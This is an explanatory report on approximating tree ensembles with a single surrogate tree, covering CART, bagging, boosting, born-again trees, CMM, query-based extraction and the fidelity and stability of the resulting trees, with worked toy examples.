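# Explaining random forests and boosted trees with a single decision tree

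## Decision trees, tree ensembles and what a one-tree explanation must preserve

A decision tree makes a prediction by putting an input through a sequence of tests. Each test, or split, checks one feature (also called a variable), such as whether x is below 3, and sends the input down one of two branches. The branches end in leaves, which each hold a predicted class or number. A tree ensemble combines many such trees by voting, averaging or summing. Random forests and boosted trees are the best-known ensembles. They usually predict better than a single tree, but a person cannot follow several hundred trees at once, so researchers have tried to replace or approximate the ensemble with one tree. A single tree built to stand in for another model is called a surrogate tree. Its usefulness depends on which properties of the ensemble it keeps.

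### Growing and reading a tree

Most single trees come from some version of CART (classification and regression trees), an algorithm Leo Breiman and three colleagues published in 1984. *Interpreting Random Forests* (Mairhöfer, Krause and colleagues, 2026) describes its steps. CART starts with all the training data in one group and searches every feature and every possible split value for the split that most reduces impurity. Impurity is commonly measured by the Gini index for classes, which is one minus the sum of the squared class shares, and by the variance for numerical outcomes. The gain from a split is the impurity of the parent group minus the average impurity of the two child groups, weighted by their sizes.

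A group of five ill and five healthy patients has a Gini index of 1 − (0.5² + 0.5²) = 0.5. If a split on age puts four ill patients and one healthy patient on one side, and one ill and four healthy on the other, each side has an index of 1 − (0.8² + 0.2²) = 0.32, so the gain is 0.5 − 0.32 = 0.18. CART chooses the split with the largest gain, then repeats the search inside each child group. It stops splitting a group when the group contains only one class or when any further split would leave too few observations on one side. The search is greedy, meaning that it chooses each split for its immediate gain and never revises an earlier one.

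A reader follows an input from the top of the finished tree to its leaf. The splits along the way form a rule, so four sentences can explain every prediction made by a tree with four leaves. *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) fits a four-leaf tree to predict household income using data from the 2022 General Social Survey, with splits on features such as the spouse's years of education.

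### Why the tree changes when the data change

The structure that makes a tree readable is unstable. *Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures* (Breiman, 2001) reported that removing a random 2–3% of the training data could produce a quite different tree with almost the same test error. Breiman's explanation is that many different trees have about the same error, so a slight change in the data makes the procedure switch from one to another. Greedy growth adds to the instability. If two candidates for the first split are nearly tied, losing a few observations can reverse their order, and all later splits then operate on different groups.

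*Improving Stability in Decision Tree Models* (Bertsimas and Digalakis, 2023) gives the example of a hospital that trains a tree on a small data set, then retrains it after collecting data from more patients. The new tree may look very different from the one physicians had learned to trust, even if it predicts about equally well. Two trees can have semantic stability, meaning they agree on nearly every patient, but lack structural stability because their splits differ. Structural stability matters at least as much when the tree is meant to be read. In this report, stability means that repeating a procedure on fresh samples yields the same tree.

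### How ensembles gain accuracy

Bagging turns this instability to advantage. Breiman (1996), in *Bagging Predictors*, started from an idealised case in which one could draw many independent training sets, grow a tree on each and average the predictions. For a fixed input with true value y, write T for one tree's prediction and M for the mean prediction over all training sets. Then

average of (y − T)² = (y − M)² + variance of T.

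The left side is the expected squared error of a single tree, and the first term on the right is the squared error of the averaged predictor. Averaging therefore reduces the error by the variance of the trees' predictions. If the true value is 10 and two trees predict 8 and 12, each has a squared error of 4 and their average has an error of zero. If both predict 8, the variance is zero and averaging doesn't reduce the error.

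In practice there is only one training set, so bagging simulates others by resampling it. It draws N cases at random with replacement from the original N, which leaves out about 37% of them, and grows a tree on the sample. After repeating this, say, 50 times, it averages the trees' predictions or takes a majority vote. Voting can help a lot even when single trees are mediocre. Breiman considers an input whose true class is 1 with probability 0.9 and for which 60% of trees predict class 1. A randomly chosen tree is right with probability 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.58, whereas the majority vote is always for class 1 and is right with probability 0.9. Voting can also amplify mistakes, because if most trees predict the wrong class for an input, the majority vote is always for that class.

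Random forests add a second source of variety. At each node the algorithm considers only a small random selection of features, so that one strong feature cannot dominate every tree. Breiman (2001), in *Random Forests*, derived an upper bound on a forest's error rate,

error ≤ ρ(1 − s²) / s²,

where s, the strength, is the average margin by which votes for the correct class exceed votes for its strongest rival, and ρ is the average correlation between the trees' margins. The bound is loose, as Breiman acknowledged, but it identifies the two quantities that matter. Good trees help, and so do trees that err in different places.

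Boosting grows its trees in sequence. *A Short Introduction to Boosting* (Freund and Schapire, 1999) describes AdaBoost, which starts by giving all training examples equal weight. After each round, the algorithm raises the weight of the examples that the latest tree misclassified and lowers the weight of the rest. A tree with weighted error e receives a voting weight of ½ ln((1 − e)/e), so a tree with 20% error gets about 0.69 and one with 40% error about 0.20. *Greedy Function Approximation* (Friedman, 1999) generalised the idea to gradient boosting. For squared error, each new tree fits the residuals, the differences between the true values and the running total, and the algorithm adds the tree's output to that total. If the true value is 10 and the total so far is 7, the next tree is fitted to the remaining 3. A late tree in a boosted ensemble only corrects the trees before it and makes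 little sense on its own, whereas each tree in a random forest is a complete, if weak, predictor.

The table below compares Breiman's error rates from the three works on four small data sets. Each rate is an average over 100 repetitions, with a random tenth of the data held out for testing.

| Data set | One tree | Bagged trees | Random forest | AdaBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 3.7% | 2.9% | 3.2% |
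| Ionosphere (radar) | 11.2% | 7.9% | 5.5% | 6.4% |
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 23.9% | 24.2% | 26.6% |
| Glass | 30.4% | 23.6% | 22.0% | 22.0% |

The forest halves the error on the first two data sets but barely changes it on diabetes, where AdaBoost does worse than one tree. Breiman conjectured that bagging could do little to reduce the error on the diabetes data because it was already close to the lowest attainable. The accuracy an ensemble adds, which a one-tree explanation could lose, therefore varies considerably between problems.

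In the bagging paper, Breiman concluded, "What one loses, with the trees, is a simple and interpretable structure." In the income example, Liu and colleagues also fitted 500 boosted trees of depth 6 to the survey. Each of these trees can have up to 64 leaves, so the ensemble can have up to 32,000 rules, compared with four in the small tree. The ensemble explained 55% of the variance in income on new data, and the small tree explained 28%. A larger single tree might have narrowed that gap, but it would have had more rules to read.

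### A forest small enough to check by hand

A forest of three one-split trees is enough to show what a surrogate can lose. The inputs have two features, x and y, and the classes are A and B.

- Tree 1 predicts A if x is below 3, otherwise B.
- Tree 2 predicts B if y is below 3, otherwise A.
- Tree 3 predicts A if x is below 5, otherwise B.

The forest predicts whichever class gets at least two votes. Its split values divide the plane into six rectangular cells. No tree changes its vote within a cell, so the forest's prediction is constant there. The last two columns show the prediction of a candidate surrogate (the single split "A if x is below 3, otherwise B") and the area of each cell when x runs from 0 to 8 and y from 0 to 6.

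| Cell | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Tree 3 | Forest | Surrogate | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x below 3, y below 3 | A | B | A | A | A | 9 |
| x below 3, y at least 3 | A | A | A | A | A | 9 |
| x from 3 to below 5, y below 3 | B | B | A | B | B | 6 |
| x from 3 to below 5, y at least 3 | B | A | A | A | B | 6 |
| x at least 5, y below 3 | B | B | B | B | B | 9 |
| x at least 5, y at least 3 | B | A | B | B | B | 9 |

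An investigator's access to the forest determines how much of this table they can see. With query access, they can only submit inputs and receive predictions. Submitting x = 4, y = 5 returns A, but doesn't show that the forest's behaviour changes at x = 5, and further queries can only narrow down where the change lies. With structural access, they can read the splits and leaves, list all six cells and work out the prediction in each. Methods that need only query access work on any model that returns predictions, including a neural network, while those that need structural access work only on trees and tree ensembles because they have to read splits. Mairhöfer and colleagues make this distinction among the methods they compare, some of which train a new model on the forest's predictions while others select or assemble parts of the forest itself.

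### Fidelity, accuracy, structure and size

Fidelity is the share of inputs, under a stated distribution, on which the surrogate and the original model agree. For numerical predictions, a measure of closeness such as the root mean squared difference is used instead. In the example, the two models disagree only in the fourth cell, which covers 6 of the 48 units of area. With x and y uniform over the rectangle, the surrogate's fidelity is therefore 42/48, or 87.5%. An exact tree, which gives the ensemble's prediction for every possible input, has a fidelity of 100% under any distribution.

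Accuracy is the share of inputs on which a model's prediction matches the true outcome. A surrogate's accuracy can differ from its fidelity to the forest. If the true class is A exactly when x is below 3, the surrogate is 100% accurate and the forest only 87.5%. The surrogate is then the better predictor, but it misrepresents the forest in the cell where the forest is wrong, which is the cell an auditor most needs to see. Two models with equal accuracy can also disagree. With two classes, they disagree wherever exactly one of them is right, so two models that are each 90% accurate can disagree on as many as 20% of inputs.

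A surrogate can also have high fidelity without using the features the forest uses. If we add a third feature z that always equals x in the data, perhaps the same length recorded by a second instrument, the tree "A if z is below 3, otherwise B" has the same 87.5% fidelity as before but shares no feature with the forest. Changing z alone would never change the forest's prediction, so the tree could mislead a reader about which features the forest uses. Structural similarity is a separate measure that compares the features in the surrogate with those in the ensemble's splits. In simulations by Mairhöfer and colleagues, a linear model reproduced a forest's predictions well where the true effects were linear, but had low structural similarity. In two other simulated settings, a single tree taken from the forest matched the forest's use of features best and its predictions worst. Structural similarity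 is still a coarse measure when it compares only which features appear, because two trees can split on the same features at different values and in a different order.

Size, counted here in splits or leaves, is the easiest of these to measure. A tree with two branches at every split has one more leaf than splits. Depth, the number of splits on the longest path, is the most conditions a reader must keep in mind for one prediction. Smaller surrogates tend to lose fidelity or accuracy. *Clustering-Based Artificial Tree Ensembles for Random Forest Approximation* (Kronziel, Wieder and colleagues, 2026) compared small groups of trees as stand-ins for a forest. On benchmark data, groups picked from the forest generally had higher fidelity and accuracy, whereas groups of newly constructed trees had fewer leaves.

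Fidelity also depends on the distribution of inputs used to measure it. The 87.5% above assumes that every part of the rectangle is equally likely. If 30% of real inputs fell in the fourth cell, the same surrogate would have a fidelity of 70%, and if none did, 100%. Measured fidelity also varies by chance. About 7% of the time, 20 test points drawn uniformly from the rectangle all miss the fourth cell, which gives a measured fidelity of 100% when the true figure is 87.5%. More test points reduce this sampling error, but the result still depends on the distribution they are drawn from. For example, if x and y described loan applicants and no past applicant had fallen in the fourth cell, the surrogate would score 100% on any number of past records and still misstate the forest's decision for the first new applicant who fell there.

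## Training a new tree on an ensemble's answers

The most direct way to get one tree out of an ensemble is to assemble a set of inputs, record the ensemble's prediction for each, and grow an ordinary tree on the results. Breiman and Shang proposed this in a 1996 technical report, "Born again trees". Vidal, Pacheco and Schiffer (2020), in *Born-Again Tree Ensembles*, credit them with the first attempt to replace a tree ensemble with a newly built, simpler classifier. Breiman and Shang used the ensemble to create a data set, then grew a tree on it that came close to the ensemble's accuracy. They proposed the same treatment for neural networks, as Furlanello and colleagues (2018) note in *Born-Again Neural Networks*. That is possible because labelling inputs needs only query access. (Vidal and colleagues later reused the name "born-again" for exact trees.)

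Pedro Domingos published a similar method, Combined Multiple Models or CMM, in 1997 and evaluated it further in 1998. It has five steps.

1. Train an ensemble on the original data.
2. Generate a large number of artificial inputs.
3. Label each one with the ensemble's prediction.
4. Add the original examples.
5. Train one model on all of these examples, using the algorithm that built the ensemble's members.

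### What the artificial examples add

The artificial examples contain only what the ensemble has learned, including its mistakes. They still help because a tree-growing algorithm runs short of data quickly. If it starts with 400 cases and every split divides a group evenly, five levels of splits leave about a dozen cases in each group, so chance strongly affects the next split. An ensemble can label 100,000 inputs to use in place of those 400. Its labels are also consistent, because it always gives identical inputs the same prediction, whereas two patients with identical measurements may have different outcomes.

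Suppose we draw many points uniformly from the rectangle, label them with the three-tree forest from the previous section, and run CART. About half the points are in class A, so the Gini index starts at 0.5. A split at x = 3 puts only A on one side and leaves one-fifth A on the other, for a gain of 0.3. A split at x = 5 also gains 0.3, while a split at y = 3 gains only 0.03. Chance differences in the sample therefore decide which x value CART splits at first. In either case, it next splits at the other x value and then at y = 3. The finished tree has four leaves and agrees with the forest except in thin strips along the boundaries, because CART can only place a split between two sampled points.

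If the generator never produces a point in the fourth cell (x from 3 to below 5, y at least 3), however, the split at x = 3 fits every example. CART then stops there and returns the one-split surrogate from the previous section, which has a fidelity of 87.5%.

### Where the inputs come from

The ideal inputs would be fresh, unlabelled cases from the same source as the training data. Liu, Fusi and Mackey (2018) point out that often none remain once the original model has been trained, so researchers generate synthetic ones. CMM generates them from the ensemble's rules. *Pedagogical Rule Extraction to Learn Interpretable Models* (Arzamasov, Jochum and Böhm, 2021) explains that CMM samples uniformly inside the region each rule defines, and that the number of points is proportional to the number of training cases the rule covers. If one rule covers 60 training cases and another covers 40, the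 first region receives one and a half times as many synthetic points. The points therefore reflect how the data are distributed across regions, but not how they cluster inside a region.

This generator needs structural access, because it has to read the rules. With a different generator, the rest of CMM needs only query access.

Arzamasov and colleagues compared generators on 30 data sets with two classes and numerical features. They trained a random forest or boosted trees on 100 or 400 cases, added artificial inputs labeled by that ensemble until they had 100,000 examples in all, and grew a tree on the combined set. They repeated this 25 times per data set. Their CMM-style generator took its regions from a random forest, whereas Domingos's took them from an ensemble of rule sets. The table shows the general tendency with 400 training cases, both for trees limited to eight leaves and for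 trees whose number of leaves was tuned by cross-validation (testing candidate sizes on held-out parts of the training data).

| Generator | How it makes a new input | Accuracy compared with a tree grown on the original data alone |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | Draws each feature separately, evenly between its lowest and highest observed values | Lower |
| Normal | Draws each feature separately from a bell curve with the observed mean and spread | Lower |
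| CMM-style | Draws evenly inside each rule's region | Lower |
| Kernel density | Picks a training case and shifts all its features slightly at random | Higher |
| MUNGE | Shifts some features of a training case, by amounts that depend on the distance to its nearest neighbour | Higher |
| SMOTE | Picks a point between a training case and one of its near neighbours | Higher |

The three helpful generators stay close to real cases, so they preserve the way features vary together. Drawing each feature separately can produce a 20-year-old with 40 years of work experience. The ensemble will still label that person, and the new tree may use a split on them. With more features, a larger share of the draws is wasted. If real cases occupy half the range of each of ten features, only about one in a thousand uniform draws lands among them.

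When Arzamasov and colleagues set aside some real unlabelled cases and had the ensemble label them, the resulting models tended to be even more accurate than those based on kernel density, although there were never more real cases than synthetic ones. Once there were enough artificial examples, leaving the original ones out of the final training set gave almost the same results.

The CMM-style generator's poor results depend on the limit on tree size. When tree size was only loosely limited, almost all the generators improved accuracy. The researchers concluded that some generators help only if the final model has many rules. Domingos put no limit on the number of rules, so his results have to be interpreted with the size of his models in mind.

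### What CMM kept and what it cost

Domingos (1998) evaluated CMM on 26 benchmark data sets, with bagging as the ensemble method. The base learner was C4.5RULES, which grows a decision tree with the C4.5 algorithm and turns it into if-then rules. On average, CMM kept 60% of bagging's accuracy gain over a single run of C4.5RULES. Its rule sets were typically 2 to 6 times as complex as the single run's, and Domingos reports that CMM also improved stability.

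Suppose a single run of C4.5RULES has an error rate of 20% and bagging lowers it to 15%. A CMM rule set that keeps 60% of this 5-point gain has an error rate of 17%. Suppose also that the single run produced ten rules with two conditions each. Domingos measured complexity by counting every condition and every conclusion, so this rule set scores 30. The CMM rule set would typically score between 60 and 180, and 25 bagged rule sets of the original size would score 750 together. The CMM rule set is therefore 2 points less accurate than the ensemble but several times smaller, though it is also several times larger than the rule set from the single run.

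The 60% measures accuracy and is only weak evidence about fidelity. If the invented example has two classes, a rule set that is wrong on 17% of inputs and an ensemble that is wrong on 15% could disagree on between 2% and 32% of inputs, so the rule set's fidelity could be anywhere from 68% to 98%.

Domingos also found that using more artificial examples makes the new model more accurate but larger. In the toy forest, for example, the fourth cell covers an eighth of the rectangle, so about two of 16 uniformly drawn examples fall in it. A learner that requires at least five examples in every leaf cannot give the cell its own leaf, and it returns a smaller, less faithful tree. With 800 examples, about 100 fall in the cell, which is enough for the learner to add the two splits that separate it. A large ensemble has many more cells, most of them much smaller, so the learner keeps adding rules as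 the number of examples grows, and the person running CMM has to choose that number.

### Whether the extra rules are needed

The larger rule sets might be a by-product of the method, or the ensemble's accuracy might depend on the added complexity. In *Why Does Bagging Work?*, Domingos (1997) tested the second possibility. The usual explanation was that bagging reduces variance, as in Breiman's formula. Domingos agreed that this was intuitively appealing but objected that it doesn't explain which features of a problem make bagging succeed, and he tested two other explanations.

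Domingos first tested whether bagging works because it approximates Bayesian model averaging, in which each model's vote counts in proportion to the model's probability given the data. If so, weighting the votes by that probability should have improved on bagging's equal votes. Weighted voting did worse than equal voting on a large majority of the 26 data sets, and changing the number of bootstrap samples from 25 to 10, 50 or 100 made little difference. Domingos also considered whether equal voting might work because models that fit their training samples better are overfitted and predict worse on new data. In 22 of the 26 data sets, however, models with lower error on their own samples also tended to have lower error on the cases left out of those samples.

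The other explanation was that bagging could help by replacing a model that is too simple with a more complex one. C4.5 and most similar algorithms prefer simpler models, on the assumption that these will predict better on new data, but that preference may be too strong for a given problem. Testing this explanation required a fair measure of the ensemble's complexity. Adding up the sizes of all the trees would overstate it, because they largely repeat one another, so Domingos set out to measure the complexity of a single tree with the same predictions.

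One can always build a single tree equivalent to the forest by attaching a copy of the second tree to every leaf of the first, a copy of the third to every leaf of the result, and so on, then labelling each final leaf with the majority vote. But the tree's size grows exponentially with the number of trees in the forest, so twenty-five trees with ten leaves each would give 10²⁵ leaves. The toy forest gives eight leaves, though four are enough. Domingos wanted the simplest equivalent tree but suspected that finding it was intractable. Vidal and colleagues later proved that the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case in time polynomial in its size.

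Domingos therefore approximated the simplest tree by retraining. He generated many random examples, labelled them with the bagged ensemble and trained the base learner on them. He could compare the size of this model directly with that of the model trained on the original data, because the same learner, with the same preference for simplicity, produced both. Bagging had beaten the single rule set on 22 of the 26 data sets (the paper's introduction counts 19). The retrained rule set also had a lower error than the single one on 18 of those 22. If retraining were as likely to hurt as to help, a result that good would occur about 0.2% of the time. The retrained rule set was more complex than the single one in every case, again typically by a factor of 2 to 6. When Domingos varied the amount of pruning and the number of generated examples, error tended to fall as complexity rose.

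Domingos concluded that bagging plausibly works, at least in part, by correcting an excessive preference for simple models. If that is right, only some of an ensemble's size is redundant. Merging trees that repeat one another removes the redundant part, and replacing 25 rule sets with one that is 2 to 6 times the usual size is a large reduction. Shrinking the model further, to the size of an ordinary tree, would bring back the oversimplification that bagging had corrected. Furlanello and colleagues later took a more optimistic view, writing that a model no more complex than one of an ensemble's members can often match the ensemble's performance. That is hard to reconcile with Domingos's findings, since his retrained rule sets were larger than a single run's and still recovered only 60% of the gain from bagging.

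The factor of 2 to 6 is a rough guide. C4.5 searches greedily and may use more rules than it needs to reproduce the ensemble's predictions. Random examples also make it add rules for regions where no real cases fall, and these rules don't improve accuracy. But the retrained rule set is an incomplete copy of the ensemble, and a complete one could be even larger.

The kernel density results of Arzamasov and colleagues suggest that retraining can gain some accuracy without a larger tree. The researchers limited the retrained tree to as many leaves as a tuned tree grown on the original data. Retraining still closed between 20% and 60% of the accuracy gap between the tuned tree and the ensemble. With a random forest trained on 400 cases, the retrained tree was more accurate than the tuned tree in 479 of 750 runs, equally accurate in 64 and less accurate in 207. The two sets of results are compatible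 if an ensemble improves on a single tree in two ways. It averages out splits that reflect chance in the training data, and a tree of ordinary size can benefit from this by learning from the ensemble's steadier predictions. It also draws more detailed boundaries, which a single tree needs more leaves to copy.

Copying those details may also take more examples than a fixed sample contains. Ten levels of even splits divide 100,000 examples into groups of about 98, so the algorithm is again choosing splits from a small sample, even though the ensemble could label any number of additional inputs. Later methods avoid this shortage by choosing new inputs at each node for the ensemble to label.

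## Growing a tree by querying a forest, and whether the same tree comes back

In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) grow a surrogate tree by drawing a new batch of inputs at every node, rather than using one fixed labelled set, and having the original model label each batch. The earlier Trepan algorithm did much the same with neural networks. Their method only needs to query the model, and they tested it mainly on a random forest that predicts diabetes from medical records. Drawing new inputs solves the shortage of data deep in the tree, but the draws are random, so a second run on the same forest may return a different tree.

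### Sampling inputs at each node

The algorithm first needs a model of what realistic inputs look like. Bastani and colleagues fit a Gaussian mixture to the training data. The mixture treats the population as several overlapping groups, each with its own mean and spread for every feature. Features vary independently within a group, but because the groups differ, the mixture can still represent a link between, for example, age and high cholesterol.

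The tests on the path to a node define a box in feature space, such as "age over 50". To draw an input inside the box, the algorithm first picks a group, with probability proportional to the group's weight times the share of the group inside the box. It then draws each feature from that group's bell curve, cut off at the edges of the box. Suppose a younger group makes up 70% of patients and an older group 30%, and that 1% of the younger group and 80% of the older group are over 50. The two products are 0.007 and 0.24, so 97% of the inputs for this node come from the older group.

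Every draw satisfies the tests, so the algorithm can collect as many inputs at the tenth level as at the first. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues ran a version of Breiman and Shang's born-again trees that draws from the whole mixture and discards the inputs that fail the tests. After ten even splits, about one draw in a thousand would pass them all.

The forest labels the inputs, 1,000 per node in the diabetes example, and the algorithm looks for the split with the largest gain,

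gain = H(node) − H(left branch) − H(right branch),

where H is the Gini index of a group multiplied by the probability that an input reaches it. This weighting makes gains comparable across the tree. A split that lowers the Gini index by 0.1 in a leaf that 40% of inputs reach has a gain of 0.04, while one that lowers it by 0.3 in a leaf that 5% of inputs reach has a gain of 0.015. The algorithm splits the leaf with the largest gain first and continues until the tree reaches its size limit.

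### What the convergence theorem guarantees

With unlimited queries, the algorithm would compute every gain exactly and always grow the same tree, the limiting greedy tree. Bastani and colleagues prove that, for any tolerances ε and δ, enough queries per node ensure that the extracted tree agrees with the limiting tree on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs from the mixture, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works down from the root. If nearly the same inputs reach a node in both trees, the estimated gains are close to the true ones, so the split is close to the best one and nearly the same inputs reach the next level.

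The theorem assumes that the input distribution has a continuous, bounded density on a bounded region, and that every node has a single best split. The three-tree forest from the first section violates the second assumption. Its two best first splits, at x = 3 and x = 5, are exactly tied, so no number of queries can determine which to choose. The tie disappears if x runs from 0 to 9 instead of 0 to 8, because the split at x = 5 then gains 0.316 and the split at x = 3 gains 0.309.

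Even then, the surrogate can converge without becoming faithful to the forest. If the size limit allows only one split, the surrogate converges to the tree "A if x is below 5, otherwise B" as the number of queries grows. This tree disagrees with the forest where x is at least 3 but below 5 and y is below 3, which is 6 of the 54 units of area. Fidelity therefore settles at 88.9%, and only a larger tree can raise it. In other cases, a different tree of the same size might be more faithful, because the limiting tree is grown greedily.

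The theorem also gives no formula for the number of queries, and it concerns inputs drawn from the fitted mixture, which may differ from real patients.

The team's longer working paper, *Interpreting Predictive Models for Human-in-the-Loop Analytics* (Bastani, Bastani and Kim), proves a result about the forest itself for models whose features are all yes/no. If the tree is deep enough to test all d features on every path, it matches any such model exactly with high probability, given enough samples and one clearly best split at every node. But the number of samples that is enough grows in proportion to 2^(d+3). For 382 features, about as many as the diabetes data had, that factor alone is roughly 10¹¹⁶. The working paper also notes that users found trees with more than 32 leaves hard to reason about, so a readable tree will normally be much too small for the guarantee to apply.

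### How faithful the extracted trees were

The diabetes forest used records of 578 patients from one healthcare provider, 404 for training and 174 for testing. Only 11.8% had diabetes. The forest's F1 score, which combines the share of flagged patients who have diabetes with the share of diabetic patients who are flagged, was 0.24 out of 1. The working paper instead uses AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random patient with diabetes above a random patient without it. The forest's AUROC was 0.84, compared with 0.80 for a rule list (a chain of if-then-else rules) and 0.70 for a single tree.

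To measure fidelity, Bastani and colleagues computed AUROC against the forest's predictions instead of the true diagnoses. The extracted tree scored 0.94, while neither an ordinary decision tree nor a rule list scored above 0.87. The extracted tree also beat the ordinary tree at every size they plotted, from 4 to 16 leaves. AUROC here measures how well the tree separates patients the forest calls high risk from those it calls low risk, not the share of patients on whom the two models agree.

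The table below shows fidelity for forests trained on other data sets. The CART trees learned from the forest's predictions for the original training cases only. Higher F1 scores and lower squared errors are better.

| Data set | Cases | Measure | Extracted tree | CART tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 569 | F1 | 0.957 | 0.945 |
| Dermatology | 366 | F1 | 0.970 | 0.967 |
| Prostate cancer | 97 | F1 | 0.900 | 0.818 |
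| Car fuel economy | 398 | Mean squared error | 2.29 | 2.51 |
| Student grades | 382 | Mean squared error | 0.40 | 0.64 |

The extracted tree outperforms CART every time, but often narrowly. Among the three classification tasks, its lead is largest on the prostate data, where CART had the fewest training cases.

A small difference in fidelity can mean a large difference in performance. The team also extracted trees from a controller for cart-pole, a simulated task in which a cart moves left or right to keep a pole balanced on top of it. In the workshop paper *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (Bastani, Kim and Bastani, 2017), a 31-node extracted tree chose the same action as the controller in 86.8% of test states, compared with 83.8% for a CART tree of the same size. When the trees controlled the cart, the extracted tree earned a reward of 190.0 and the CART tree 35.6, compared with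 the original controller's 200.0. A wrong push changes the states that follow, so errors can build up in a way that the share of matching actions doesn't measure.

An even smaller tree, with 7 nodes, earned 152.3. It moves the cart right exactly when the pole's velocity is at least −0.286 and its angle is at least −0.071. This rule treats left and right differently, although the physics of the task is symmetrical. The team traced the asymmetry to the simulation, where the cart usually moves left first, so the controller had encountered few of the opposite cases. It may therefore perform poorly from other starting positions.

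### What the diabetes tree revealed

One branch of the extracted diabetes tree covered patients over 50 with high cholesterol. It classified them as high risk by default but as low risk if they also, for example, had a fungal nail infection, had abdominal pain or took arthritis medication. Three physicians who examined the tree found this surprising, because none of these is known to protect against diabetes. They suggested that patients with extra diagnoses had seen a doctor recently, and that the doctor may have recommended changes that lowered their risk.

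Bastani and colleagues tested the idea on 9,370 patients from 375 other providers. Among those over 50 with high cholesterol, diabetes was more common in patients with no visit in the past year than in patients with one visit. This supports the physicians' explanation but doesn't prove it. If the explanation is right, using the forest to allocate preventive care could take care away from patients whose risk is low only because they receive it.

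A list of important features would not have shown this pattern. Abdominal pain's correlation with diabetes risk was 0.008 in the whole population but −0.098 in the subgroup, and none of the features in the branch ranked among the forest's 40 most influential. The team confirmed the effect in both the forest and the data. That check was necessary because a surrogate with imperfect fidelity can contain a branch that the forest's behaviour doesn't support.

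The workshop paper tests the method on forests with a deliberate defect. The team trained them to predict whether breast cancer would recur within 24 months, but included the time to recurrence as a feature, which reveals the answer. This feature appeared in all ten 7-node trees they extracted, and was at the root of six.

A feature's absence from the tree is weaker evidence than its presence. Gender appeared in the trees extracted from seven of ten forests that predicted student grades, and changing it shifted those forests' predictions by an average of 0.49 points out of 20. Changing gender also shifted the other three forests' predictions, by an average of 0.25 points, which an auditor who read only the trees would have missed.

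The diabetes tree also depended on which inputs the algorithm happened to draw. Bastani and colleagues extracted ten trees and compared them node by node, counting a match when both the feature and the split value were the same. On average, two trees matched at 52% of nodes with a sample size of 2,000 and at 67% with 20,000. The figures for the born-again baseline were 22% and 25%. Even with the larger sample, a third of the nodes differed, so another run might not have produced the branch that the physicians noticed.

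### Why two splits change places

Zhou and Hooker (2016), in *Interpreting Models via Single Tree Approximation*, explicitly aim to get the same tree when the procedure is repeated. They hold the forest fixed and ask how many queries each split needs before a fresh set would be likely to give the same split.

In the toy forest, where x runs from 0 to 9, the split at x = 5 is better than the split at x = 3 by only 0.0074. The split at x = 5 puts one cell of class B among the As, and the split at x = 3 puts one cell of class A among the Bs. A few extra points in either cell can reverse the ranking of the splits. From the sampling error, we calculate that the worse split scores higher about 35% of the time with 1,000 random queries, about 11% of the time with 10,000, and almost never with 100,000.

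Zhou and Hooker turn this calculation into a test. Gini indices are built from averages, so in large samples the measured difference between two candidates follows a bell curve around the true difference, with variance σ²/n. Here n is the number of queries and σ² measures how much a single query can affect the comparison. A repeat sample would vary just as much, which doubles the variance of the difference between the two results. The algorithm therefore accepts the leading split only if

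lead > z √(2σ²/n),

where z is 1.28 for a 10% risk that a repeat would reverse the order. If the lead is too small, the algorithm draws more inputs. Rearranging gives the number of queries needed,

n > 2z²σ² / lead².

In the toy example σ² is about 0.36, so the test asks for roughly 21,600 queries. Halving the lead would quadruple that number.

Most nodes have many candidate splits, so the algorithm compares the leading split with each of the others and adds up their chances of overtaking it. If three candidates have chances of 2%, 3% and 1%, the chance that any of them overtakes the leading split is at most 6%. To limit the number of candidates, Zhou and Hooker consider only split values halfway between neighbouring values in the original data, and they drop candidates that are clearly worse. They also cap the number of queries per node. When the algorithm reaches the cap, it takes the leading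 split even if the test is inconclusive.

### A depression questionnaire with four questions

On simulated data with five features, Zhou and Hooker's trees agreed with a 100-tree forest on about 95% of new inputs. Raising the cap on queries per node from 10,000 to 1,000,000 did not significantly change this figure, but the trees did become more stable as the cap rose from 100,000 to 1,000,000. At the highest cap, 100 repeated runs all produced the same structure down to the fourth layer of splits, while CART trees grown on one million forest-labelled points still varied. Measuring how often a tree agrees with the forest therefore cannot show whether repeated runs would produce the same tree.

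Reproducibility matters if the tree will be used as a medical questionnaire, where each split is a question and the patient's answer determines the next one. Zhou and Hooker used data from 836 patients, 257 of them with severe depression, who had answered 88 questions. They trained one forest and grew 100 surrogate trees from it. Each tree used at most four questions per patient and matched about 90% of the forest's classifications.

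With the cap at 1,000,000, all 100 trees had the same first two layers of splits, and 92 had the same first four. By the fifth layer there were ten different structures, and the most common appeared in 68 trees. The trees agreed more often than the 10% risk per split might suggest. Four full layers contain 15 splits, and if each had an independent 90% chance of recurring, all 15 would recur only about 21% of the time. The test is cautious because it adds up the risks from all rivals, which overstates the true risk.

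Although there were only 836 patients, some splits needed more than a million queries because so many questions and answer levels were almost equally good. Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) argued in *Approximation Trees*, based on results like these, that many surrogate trees may reflect the particular inputs in the sample more than the model they are supposed to explain. They accept that a tree that replaces the forest still shows how its own predictions are made, even if chance decided some of its splits. But a tree meant to explain the forest needs more stable splits, because readers can't learn much about the forest from a split that changes from run to run.

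### Conditions for a stable split

Lu and Lee (2025), in *Knowledge Distillation Decision Tree for Unravelling Black-Box Machine Learning Models*, object that the earlier work covered only one splitting criterion and did not establish when a split converges. They prove convergence for the usual criteria, whether the outcome is a class or a number, provided that the best split is unique, the inputs are a uniform random sample, and the search is greedy. The error in the split value then shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

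For a feature that runs from 0 to 9, their formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.014 on either side of the estimated split after 1,000 queries. In the toy example, however, 1,000 queries put the split at 3 instead of 5 about 35% of the time. The results differ because the proofs treat the model as a function of one feature. In the toy forest the class also depends on y, and the random mix of y values makes the gains noisy. The 1/n rate describes how precisely the algorithm can place a split once it is close to the right value. It doesn't cover the choice between two distant candidates or between two features.

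Lu and Lee regard exact ties as rare and harmless, since either split would be reasonable. That is fair for prediction, but it is a problem for explanation because even a near-tie can lead to a different tree, and near-ties seem common, judging by the questionnaire data.

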